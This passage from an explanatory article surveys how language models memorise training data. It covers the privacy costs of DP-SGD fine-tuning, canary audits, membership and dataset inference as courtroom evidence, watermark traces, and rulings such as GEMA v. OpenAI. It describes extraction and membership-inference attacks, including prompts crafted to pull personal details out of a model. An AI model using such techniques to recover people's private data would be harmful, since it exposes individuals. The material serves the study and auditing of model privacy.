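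Diwan and colleagues also sent VaultGemma 200 prompts such as "You can call Sarah at" and matched personal details in two of the replies to real people. They acknowledge that this is not firm evidence of memorisation. The prompts combined six templates with ten first names, so at most 60 were different. Because the model always gave its most probable answer, many of the 200 replies must have been repeats.

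### What private fine-tuning costs

The clinic would use DP-SGD when it fine-tunes its model. In experiments by Jawad and colleagues, DP-SGD stopped their own attack almost completely. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 15,000 clinical notes for three passes. The attack's AUC fell from 0.82 without differential privacy to between 0.50 and 0.51 at all four privacy settings (ε from 0.22 to 6.37).

However, the models fine-tuned with differential privacy learned much less about how clinicians write notes, so they predicted new notes far less well. Perplexity on unseen notes fell from 52.3 before fine-tuning to 11.9 after ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 26.7 at the loosest privacy setting and 33.2 at the strictest.

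Grigorenko and colleagues at the software company JetBrains report a much smaller loss of quality. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on the company's own code to suggest code to programmers. Differential privacy lowered the attack's AUC from 0.901 to 0.606, but lowered a quality score given by another language model only from 0.753 to 0.730. The score before fine-tuning was 0.676, so the private model kept most of the improvement.

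But the private model was trained on 80,000 examples and the ordinary one on 8 million, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of differential privacy. The final ε was also about 30, which makes e^ε roughly 10 trillion. A bound that loose guarantees no meaningful protection, so the evidence that the model is private comes from the attack the researchers happened to use.

A stronger attack can change the results considerably. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the billion-parameter Pythia model in four ways on several datasets. They attacked the fine-tuned models with a reference ratio based on the public base model, and with RMIA. For RMIA, they trained a reference model by the same method on another part of the private data, which few outsiders could do. The table gives the average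 AUC.

| Fine-tuning data | Attack | Without differential privacy | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the pretraining data | Reference ratio | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Similar to the pretraining data | RMIA | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Different from the pretraining data | Reference ratio | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| Different from the pretraining data | RMIA | 0.98 | 0.73 |

An evaluation that used only the reference ratio would have made ε = 8 look almost perfectly safe. However, RMIA's average AUC at ε = 0.1 was 0.61 for one group of datasets and 0.64 for the other, although the guarantee allows no more than 0.525. Either the members and non-members differed in some way besides membership, or the training did not meet its stated guarantee. The same problem may have inflated the RMIA results at ε = 8.

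LoRA usually leaked less than full fine-tuning in these tests. When Marek and colleagues compared two models that predicted GitHub code equally well, RMIA had an AUC of 0.60 against the LoRA model and 0.83 against the fully fine-tuned one. Private fine-tuning does not protect data that the base model saw in pretraining. After most types of fine-tuning, the models could still reproduce over 460 memorised pretraining passages. Prefix tuning, which trains a short set of added inputs, reduced the number most, but only to about 430.

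Standard quality measures can also fail to show a loss of accuracy. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles and had it write articles on AI topics that were too recent for its pretraining data. The share of correct claims was 32.9% before fine-tuning, 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 33.8% and 31.6% after private fine-tuning at ε = 16 and ε = 8. At ε = 8, the model had apparently learned no new facts about these topics. On science articles, the private model at ε = 16 often had a lower (better) perplexity than the ordinary one, yet made more false claims.

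Human raters found the same pattern on a smaller sample. In the better articles about AI, they judged 51% of the ordinary model's claims correct, compared with 43% for the model with ε = 16. For the clinic, this could mean draft replies that sound right but contain more mistakes.

Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, to see how often a fact must occur before a private model learns it. At ε = 13 or below, the model learned none of them, even those that appeared 60 times in each of 15 training passes. The experiment used only 30 facts, and the noise would matter less in a large dataset with large batches, so the threshold may not apply to a model like VaultGemma. Still, a model privately fine-tuned on the clinic's letters is unlikely to learn a drug's side effect that appears in only three of them.

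### Auditing with canaries

The proof behind DP-SGD holds only if the program carries out every step correctly. A bug that leaves out the noise would still produce a working model and a reassuring ε. Developers can check for such errors with canaries, which are specially made texts that they place in the training data. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, audited models fine-tuned on the Enron emails as follows:

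1. They created 6,000 canaries of one kind and inserted a random half of them into the training data.
2. They fine-tuned the model.
3. They scored every canary by how much fine-tuning had raised its log-probability.
4. They compared the scores of the inserted canaries with those of the held-out half, and turned the difference into an estimate of privacy loss.

They used a measure based on bell curves for the last step, but the ceiling on attacks gives a simpler version. Rearranging it yields:

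ε ≥ log[(true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate]

where log is the natural logarithm. If an attack catches 30% of the inserted canaries at a 1% false-positive rate, ε must be at least log(30), or 3.4. A developer who had claimed ε = 2 would then have to look for a mistake, after allowing for chance variation in the sample. The audit gives a minimum for ε and the proof gives a maximum, so a low audit result does not show that a model is private.

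An audit's result depends heavily on the canaries. Mitchell and colleagues had Gemma write plausible business emails at a high temperature, a setting that makes a model choose unlikely words more often. They compared these with real emails, filled-in templates, strings of random tokens and two other types of canary. In one test, they fine-tuned a billion-parameter Gemma 3 model with so little noise that the formal guarantee was practically worthless, and inserted each canary once. They regarded leakage as worrying if an attack could identify at least 75% of the inserted canaries at a 25% false-positive rate. Only the high-temperature emails met that threshold, so an audit with any of the other types would have suggested that the training was safe.

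A model fine-tuned with LoRA has little capacity to memorise random tokens, although their unpredictability might otherwise make them ideal canaries. The high-temperature emails are ordinary enough for the model to learn but still unusual enough for training on them to have a detectable effect. Improving the canaries further may not help much at strict privacy settings. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which tested image models, reports less consistent gains from improved canaries at ε = 1, probably because the noise hides most of the signal.

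Mitchell and colleagues also audited the common practice of releasing only text generated by a model instead of the model itself. They inserted each canary ten times, generated 100,000 emails with the fine-tuned model, and trained a second model on those emails. The second model still gave higher probabilities to the inserted canaries than to the held-out ones. The emails leaked much less than the fine-tuned model itself did, but a clinic could not assume that letters are safe to publish just because a model generated them.

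### Must a model memorise rare cases?

Better algorithms may reduce the accuracy lost to privacy, but Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that some of the loss is unavoidable. He considers a classifier, such as one that names the birds in photographs. Each label covers many subtypes, such as a species seen from an odd angle or in poor light. A few subtypes are common and many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail.

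Suppose that the training data contain just one example of some subtype, and that no other example reveals its label. The classifier can then get the subtype right only by memorising that label. If the subtype is moderately rare, it will probably come up again and memorising will pay off. If it is a freak case, memorising gains almost nothing. A single example does not show which kind it is, so the most accurate strategy is to memorise both. Feldman measures memorisation like this:

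memorisation = P(correct label, trained with the example) − P(correct label, trained without it)

Differential privacy limits this difference directly. If a classifier trained without the example would be right 10% of the time, one trained with it can be right at most 27% of the time at ε = 1.

Feldman also calculates how much accuracy this loses. With 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subtypes in a typical long-tailed pattern, each one-off training example that a classifier gets wrong raises its error on new data above the best possible by at least about 0.47/50,000. About 17% of the examples, or 8,500, are one-offs. A classifier that had to guess among ten equally common labels would get about 7,650 of them wrong, which adds 7,650 × 0.47/50,000, or about 7 percentage points, to the best possible error rate of about 15%. The extra errors fall mainly on rare subtypes, so in a medical classifier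 they would most affect patients with unusual conditions.

The argument is limited by its assumptions that the data have a long tail and that an example's label cannot be inferred from other examples. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes image and language experiments that support the theory, but says it is unclear how far the theory extends to more typical datasets. The language experiments come from *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022), the first test of the theory on language tasks. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of features.

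The theorem is also about labels, and a model can memorise a label without being able to reproduce the text that came with it. If the clinic's model remembers that a rare rash followed a particular drug, that could help with the next patient who has the same reaction. Remembering the first patient's phone number wouldn't help with anyone else, so Feldman's argument doesn't justify memorising it.

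## Can these methods prove to a court or regulator that data were used?

A novelist who claims in court that a company trained a model on her book has to show that her evidence would be unlikely if the company had not done so. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call this a training data proof. They argue that an ordinary membership inference attack cannot provide one against a commercial model, because nobody outside the company can work out how often the attack would wrongly identify a text as training data.

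### Why an outsider cannot measure false accusations

The argument starts from an imagined coin flip. The developer has collected the novel along with everything else, and flips a coin to decide whether to delete it before training. The false-positive rate is then:

false-positive rate = P(the test flags the novel, given that the developer deleted it)

Training involves chance, so this probability covers all the models the developer could have produced without the novel. Someone could estimate the probability by training many models without the novel and counting how often the test flags the novel. Researchers do this with small models, but the novelist doesn't know the rest of the training data or how the developer trained the model. Even if she did, she could not afford to train a large model many times.

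Many studies instead run the test on other texts that the model cannot have trained on, and count the false alarms. This gives an error rate for one model across many texts, but the novelist needs the rate for one text across many models. Zhang and colleagues use an extreme hypothetical case to show how much the two rates can differ. Suppose that models trained without the novel have a loss of 0 on it half the time and 1 the other half, while their loss on every other unseen text is always 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 will wrongly flag the novel half the time but will never flag the other texts. Real losses are less erratic, but Hayes and colleagues found that their verdicts on many texts depended on the random seed.

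The comparison texts may also be newer than the novel, which was the flaw in WikiMIA. Comparing texts published just before the end of the model's training data with texts published just after reduces the difference in date, but it works only for texts from a short period. A model's data may end in April 2023, but if the developer last copied a newspaper's website in 2022, none of the newspaper's articles from April 2023 would be members. Recent articles have also had little time to spread to other sites, so the model is less likely to have memorised them.

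All this applies to outsiders. Banaei and colleagues had the data and recipe for a late stage of OLMo 2's training, so they could measure the effect of leaving documents out. A court could in principle order a developer to run a similar experiment, but it could also order the developer to disclose its training data, which would usually make the experiment unnecessary.

### Does a larger collection help?

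A publisher with many texts can add up weak evidence from all of them. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) call this dataset inference, and in *LLM Dataset Inference* they proceed roughly as follows:

1. The publisher gathers the suspect texts and a set of similar texts that it never released.
2. An investigator computes dozens of membership scores for every text.
3. Using half of the texts, the investigator learns which scores best separate the two groups.
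4. The investigator combines those scores for the other half and tests whether the two groups' averages differ by more than chance would explain.

Maini and colleagues tested this method on Pythia models, using the training and held-out portions of the Pile. It detected the training data in every subset they tested and raised no false alarms, although their threshold allowed false alarms up to 10% of the time, which is lenient for an accusation. Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 pairs of documents to meet a stricter standard, but they had an almost perfect reference model.

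Both results depend on unreleased texts that differ from the suspect texts only in whether the developer used them. Maini and colleagues suggest that an author could use earlier drafts. But a published article is usually more polished than its drafts, so a model that has seen neither may still assign the final version a higher probability. Suppose this makes the published versions 0.01 per token more probable on average, with a standard deviation of 0.031 between articles. Over 100 articles, the difference amounts to 3.2 standard errors, and the publisher would wrongly conclude with high confidence that the developer had used them.

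Choosing at random which of two equally finished versions to publish would remove this difference, but publication itself creates another. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random from a list, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". A developer then trains a model on the web but removes every excerpt from her books. The model will still assign a higher probability to the real text than to a version about Leo Osborne, because its training data include reviews, encyclopedia entries and fan sites about Harry Potter. To measure the false-positive rate properly, someone would have to rewrite all those pages to fit the other name, then train a new model on them.

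This objection is weaker for texts that nobody discusses. Nobody publishes reviews of a company's internal manuals, for example, so random selection could work well for them.

### One random string in a thousand

A canary avoids both difficulties if the publisher prepares it before the developer collects the data. For example:

1. A newspaper generates 1,000 random strings of the same length.
2. It draws one at random and hides it in the code of a web page, where a program that copies pages will find it but readers will not.
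3. It keeps the other 999 secret.
4. When a new model appears, the newspaper computes the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them from lowest to highest.

If the developer never used the published string, nothing distinguishes it from the other 999, and it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first. It has a 1 in 100 chance of landing in the top ten. In general, for N strings and a rule that accuses the developer when the published one is among the top k:

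false-positive rate ≤ k/N

The proof is that, for any model, at most k strings can occupy the top k places, and the newspaper drew its string without regard to the model. The model may happen to assign one string an unusually high probability, but the newspaper is unlikely to have drawn that one. The newspaper therefore doesn't need to train another model or know anything about the developer's data.

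The 1 in 1,000 is the chance of such a result if the developer did not use the string. The chance that the developer is innocent also depends on the other evidence. If the newspaper tests 50 models and reports only the one that ranks its string first, the chance of at least one false accusation rises to as much as 5%. A judge would also want to know that the draw was random, so the newspaper could deposit the full list and a record of how it made the draw with a notary before publication.

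The string must be meaningless, because readers might repeat an invented fact or a striking sentence elsewhere. Another site could still copy a meaningless string by copying the whole page, including its hidden code. If the string then ranked first, that would show that the model had trained on some copy of the page, but not which one.

A single string may affect the model too little to rank near the top of its list. Suppose the newspaper puts a separate canary in each of 100 articles, and the published strings rank on average 42% of the way down their lists. If the model had not been trained on the articles, the average should be about 50%, with a standard error of 2.9 percentage points. The result is 2.8 standard errors below 50%, which would happen by chance about once in 360 attempts. Unlike drafts, the unpublished strings are a fair comparison, so using more articles makes the evidence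 more reliable.

The ranking needs token probabilities or a good substitute for them, which many chat services do not provide. It is also too late to add canaries to a book that a developer has already collected.

### Copyright traps and watermarks in tests

In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) inserted made-up passages into books used to train CroissantLLM, a French and English model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 3 trillion tokens. Medium-length passages were undetectable even when repeated 100 times in a book, but 100-token passages repeated 1,000 times were detectable, with an AUC of 0.75.

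A thousand copies of such a passage total 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, so this is practical only where the text can be hidden, as on a web page. Deduplication would also remove most of the copies. In a follow-up with a fine-tuned model, the same group varied four tokens between copies to make them harder to find. This lowered the AUC only from 0.90 to 0.87. Zhang and colleagues point out that the original study did not use a ranking test or set a limit on false accusations. An author who drew the trap at random from a list could do both.

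A watermark spreads the random signal through the text. A secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and a language model writing or rewriting the text slightly favours the green ones. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can count the green tokens. In an example that Zhang and colleagues cite, a passage that would be expected to contain about 9 green tokens without a watermark has 28, which would happen by chance about 7 times in 10¹⁴.

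That figure applies to a passage that carries the watermark. A model trained on watermarked text probably favours green tokens far more weakly in its output, so the investigator needs much more text. Suppose a quarter of tokens would be green by chance and training raises the share to 26%. The excess is 2.3 standard errors in 10,000 tokens, which is suggestive, and 7.3 in 100,000 tokens, which is practically conclusive.

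Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on watermarked text leaves a detectable trace in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*. They fine-tuned a Llama model on answers written by another language model, some of them watermarked. Even when only 5% of the training text carried the watermark, they detected its trace, and the probability of so strong a result by chance was less than 1 in 100,000. In a vast pretraining collection, however, watermarked text would probably make up a much smaller share than in this fine-tuning experiment. The method suits a company that suspects a rival of training on its chatbot's replies, but a novelist would have to let a language model reword her book to use it.

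### Extraction as evidence

The third route needs no preparation. If a model writes out a long, distinctive passage, an author can argue that a model that had not trained on the passage would almost never do so. Zhang and colleagues give a rough formula:

false-positive rate ≲ number of prompts tried / number of plausible continuations

With 10,000 prompts and 10¹⁵ plausible continuations, the rate would be about 1 in 100 billion. The formula explains why researchers want long outputs, which have more possible alternatives, and short prompts, which can't contain the answer.

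But it assumes that all the continuations are about equally likely beforehand, which is never quite true, and no one can count them. Running the same procedure on matched non-members gives a firmer threshold. The objection about using one model and many texts applies to that comparison, but it matters less for 50-token passages because models very rarely complete unseen text of that length.

Even a successful extraction does not identify which copy the developer used, and a failed one proves little.

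### GEMA against OpenAI

The first major European ruling on memorised text relied on this kind of evidence. GEMA, a German society that manages songwriters' rights, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". The Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour on 11 November 2025 (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025).

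GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were. They used GPT-4 and customised versions of GPT-4o that had web search switched off so they could not look the lyrics up. ChatGPT returned the lyrics with some changes. OpenAI replied that a user can steer the chatbot into producing almost anything, and showed the court a series of 13 small tasks that produced a few lines from two of the songs. One task asked for the German word for an electrical device that moves air. The judges found these tasks far removed from GEMA's simple questions. They also ruled out chance as an explanation for ChatGPT's output because the lyrics were too long and complex.

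The judgment lists the lyrics' presence in the training data among the facts of the case, so the court did not have to decide whether OpenAI had used them. Comparing the lyrics with ChatGPT's answers proved that the models had memorised the lyrics. The judgment also records that researchers can recognise memorised output without the training data, by combining measures such as perplexity. That claim is reasonable for a long passage, but perplexity alone is poor evidence about a text that a model does not reproduce.

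The court held that memorised lyrics are copies inside the model. It compared lyrics spread across the model's weights to compressed music and image files, and did not require GEMA to identify which weights hold a song. European law allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, but the court held that this exception does not cover copies that remain in the finished model. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court also held OpenAI responsible for the answers, because the questions were too simple to count as provoking them. The court ordered OpenAI to stop, disclose its revenue from the lyrics and pay damages.

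The judgment is not final. According to the law firm MME (2026), OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025. The appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026, when the lower court also ruled for GEMA against Suno, a company whose AI generates music. That judgment is not final either. *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report by the music site laut.de, says Suno had admitted using one of the six songs, "Forever Young", during development.

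The European Union's Court of Justice may settle some of the legal questions in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. Digital Policy Alert reports that the court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, found in his opinion of 3 November 2026 that a chatbot may infringe publishers' rights when it reuses press articles in real time. That finding concerns articles the chatbot fetches while preparing an answer, so it does not depend on memorisation. Digital Policy Alert lists the case as still under deliberation.

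### What extraction meant in Bartz and Kadrey

Two American rulings from June 2025 depended on fair use, a defence that allows some copying without the owner's permission. The authors who sued didn't need a membership test in either case, because the evidence already showed that the companies had used their books.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the authors who sued did not allege that Claude had given infringing copies to users. The judge assumed that the models had retained compressed copies of the books, and still held that the training was fair use. He added that infringing outputs would have made it a different case. He treated Anthropic's library of pirated books separately and did not accept fair use as a defence for it. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle that part of the case.

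In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the plaintiffs argued that Llama could reproduce their books. The judge found that it produced no more than about 50 words from any one book, even with prompts designed to bring out training text, and considered this too little to matter. He ruled for Meta, but stressed that the plaintiffs had presented too little evidence of harm to the market for their books.

That finding depended on the books and methods before the court. The study of 200 books later recovered almost all of one novel from Llama 3.1 70B but practically nothing of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, so extracting one book provides little evidence about another author's claim, even when the claim involves the same model.

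### Twenty-four conversations in twenty million

The *New York Times* and other news organisations are suing OpenAI and Microsoft in New York, and the parties disagree about how much ChatGPT repeats, or "regurgitates". On 4 September 2026, both sides asked the judge to decide the case without a trial. *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026) describes the competing figures.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
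| OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations | 24 exact repetitions, or 0.00012% |
| The publishers' experts analysed the conversations | 0.00011% for the *Times*, 0.000002% for *The Intercept* |
| The publishers' experts sent over 250 million prompts to models, including non-public ones | Partial repetition of under 2.6% of the works, averaging less than 4.4% of each |

The two sides nearly agree about the conversations and mainly dispute what to count. The first two rows estimate how often ordinary users receive copied text. Most ChatGPT users never ask about a news article, so the percentage is tiny, but the same rate would still produce 1,200 repetitions in a billion conversations. The third row comes closer to measuring what a determined person can get out of the models, some of which the public cannot use.

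Neither rate measures how many of the articles OpenAI trained on. A rate may be low because the model memorised little, filters work well or few users asked for the articles. If the chatbot can search the web, a high rate may not come from training at all, so an investigator has to switch search off, as GEMA's lawyers did, or use a version without it.

### Is memorised text a copy?

If a model is itself a copy of the books it has memorised, a company may infringe copyright by storing it, even if no user ever sees a copied sentence. Anyone who downloads an open model would make another copy of the books, and a court could order the company to destroy the model.

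A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann argue in *The Files are in the Computer* (2025) that a model that has memorised a substantial part of a work contains a copy of it. On their account, extraction reveals a copy that was already in the model, and the prompt helps bring the text out but does not supply it. The chance of generating the passage must be high enough to rule out coincidence, but it can still be low by ordinary standards. The Munich court cited their article and similarly held that a text in a model can be a copy even if it is difficult to extract.

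Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect American courts to apply a stricter test. They think a model holds a copy in the legal sense only if someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. American law requires a copy to be "fixed", meaning stable enough for people to perceive or reproduce the work for more than a passing moment. Cooper, who co-wrote both articles, still regards weakly memorised text as encoded in the model, but he and Lemley doubt that this meets the legal definition.

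Lemley and Cooper compare three situations. Llama 3.1 70B will write out a Harry Potter novel from a short opening in the same way every time, which is close enough to a stored file that a court would probably call it a copy. Thousands of attempts on *Sandman Slim* recover no significant part of the book, so the model contains no copy in any useful legal sense. Between these are works that emerge only after hundreds or thousands of attempts. In that case, Lemley and Cooper compare the model to a huge tree of possible texts. They find it hard to say that one success in 1,000 attempts was already stored in the model if the 999 failures were not.

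They see a weakness in this comparison. The successful text may be far more probable than any single failure, so a search for the most probable continuation may find it at once even when random sampling takes a thousand tries. How easily a work can be extracted therefore depends on the method, and the same model could come to count as a copy when researchers invent a better extraction method.

Even if a court found that the model is a copy, the company could still argue fair use, or argue that an inaccessible copy is too trivial to count. Lemley and Cooper would prefer a rule based on what the model outputs, but doubt that current law allows it. Lemley has represented AI companies, including the defendants in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. American courts have not yet decided whether a model is a copy. In November 2025 an English court held, on a related question, that the image generator Stable Diffusion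 was not itself an infringing copy of Getty Images' pictures.

### When is a model anonymous?

European data protection law requires the company to produce much of the evidence. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but not anonymous information, so a developer has good reason to argue that its finished model is anonymous. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models do not store personal data.

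The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, rejected any such general rule in its Opinion 28/2024 that December. The Board wrote that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model, or obtain such data by querying it, whether on purpose or by accident. In judging this, authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

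The attacks therefore become part of the legal test. The Board says a developer should test for attacks including membership inference, regurgitation and reconstruction, and expects it to document the results. If an authority cannot confirm from the documents that the model is anonymous, it can conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to show compliance.

The objection about false-positive rates is much weaker when developers test their own models. A developer knows what it trained on, can hold back a random set of comparable records, and can insert canaries before training. Zhang and colleagues accept that membership inference is sound under such conditions. The harder problem is that an attack nobody tried might succeed. For example, a clinic might show that its model never quotes a patient's letter, but a membership inference attack could still reveal that she was a patient there.

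The Board set no numerical limit for acceptable risk, so authorities have to judge each model separately. If a developer used personal data unlawfully but the finished model is anonymous, the Board considers that the GDPR does not apply to the model's later operation. If the model is not anonymous, another company that deploys it may have to check whether the developer obtained the data lawfully.
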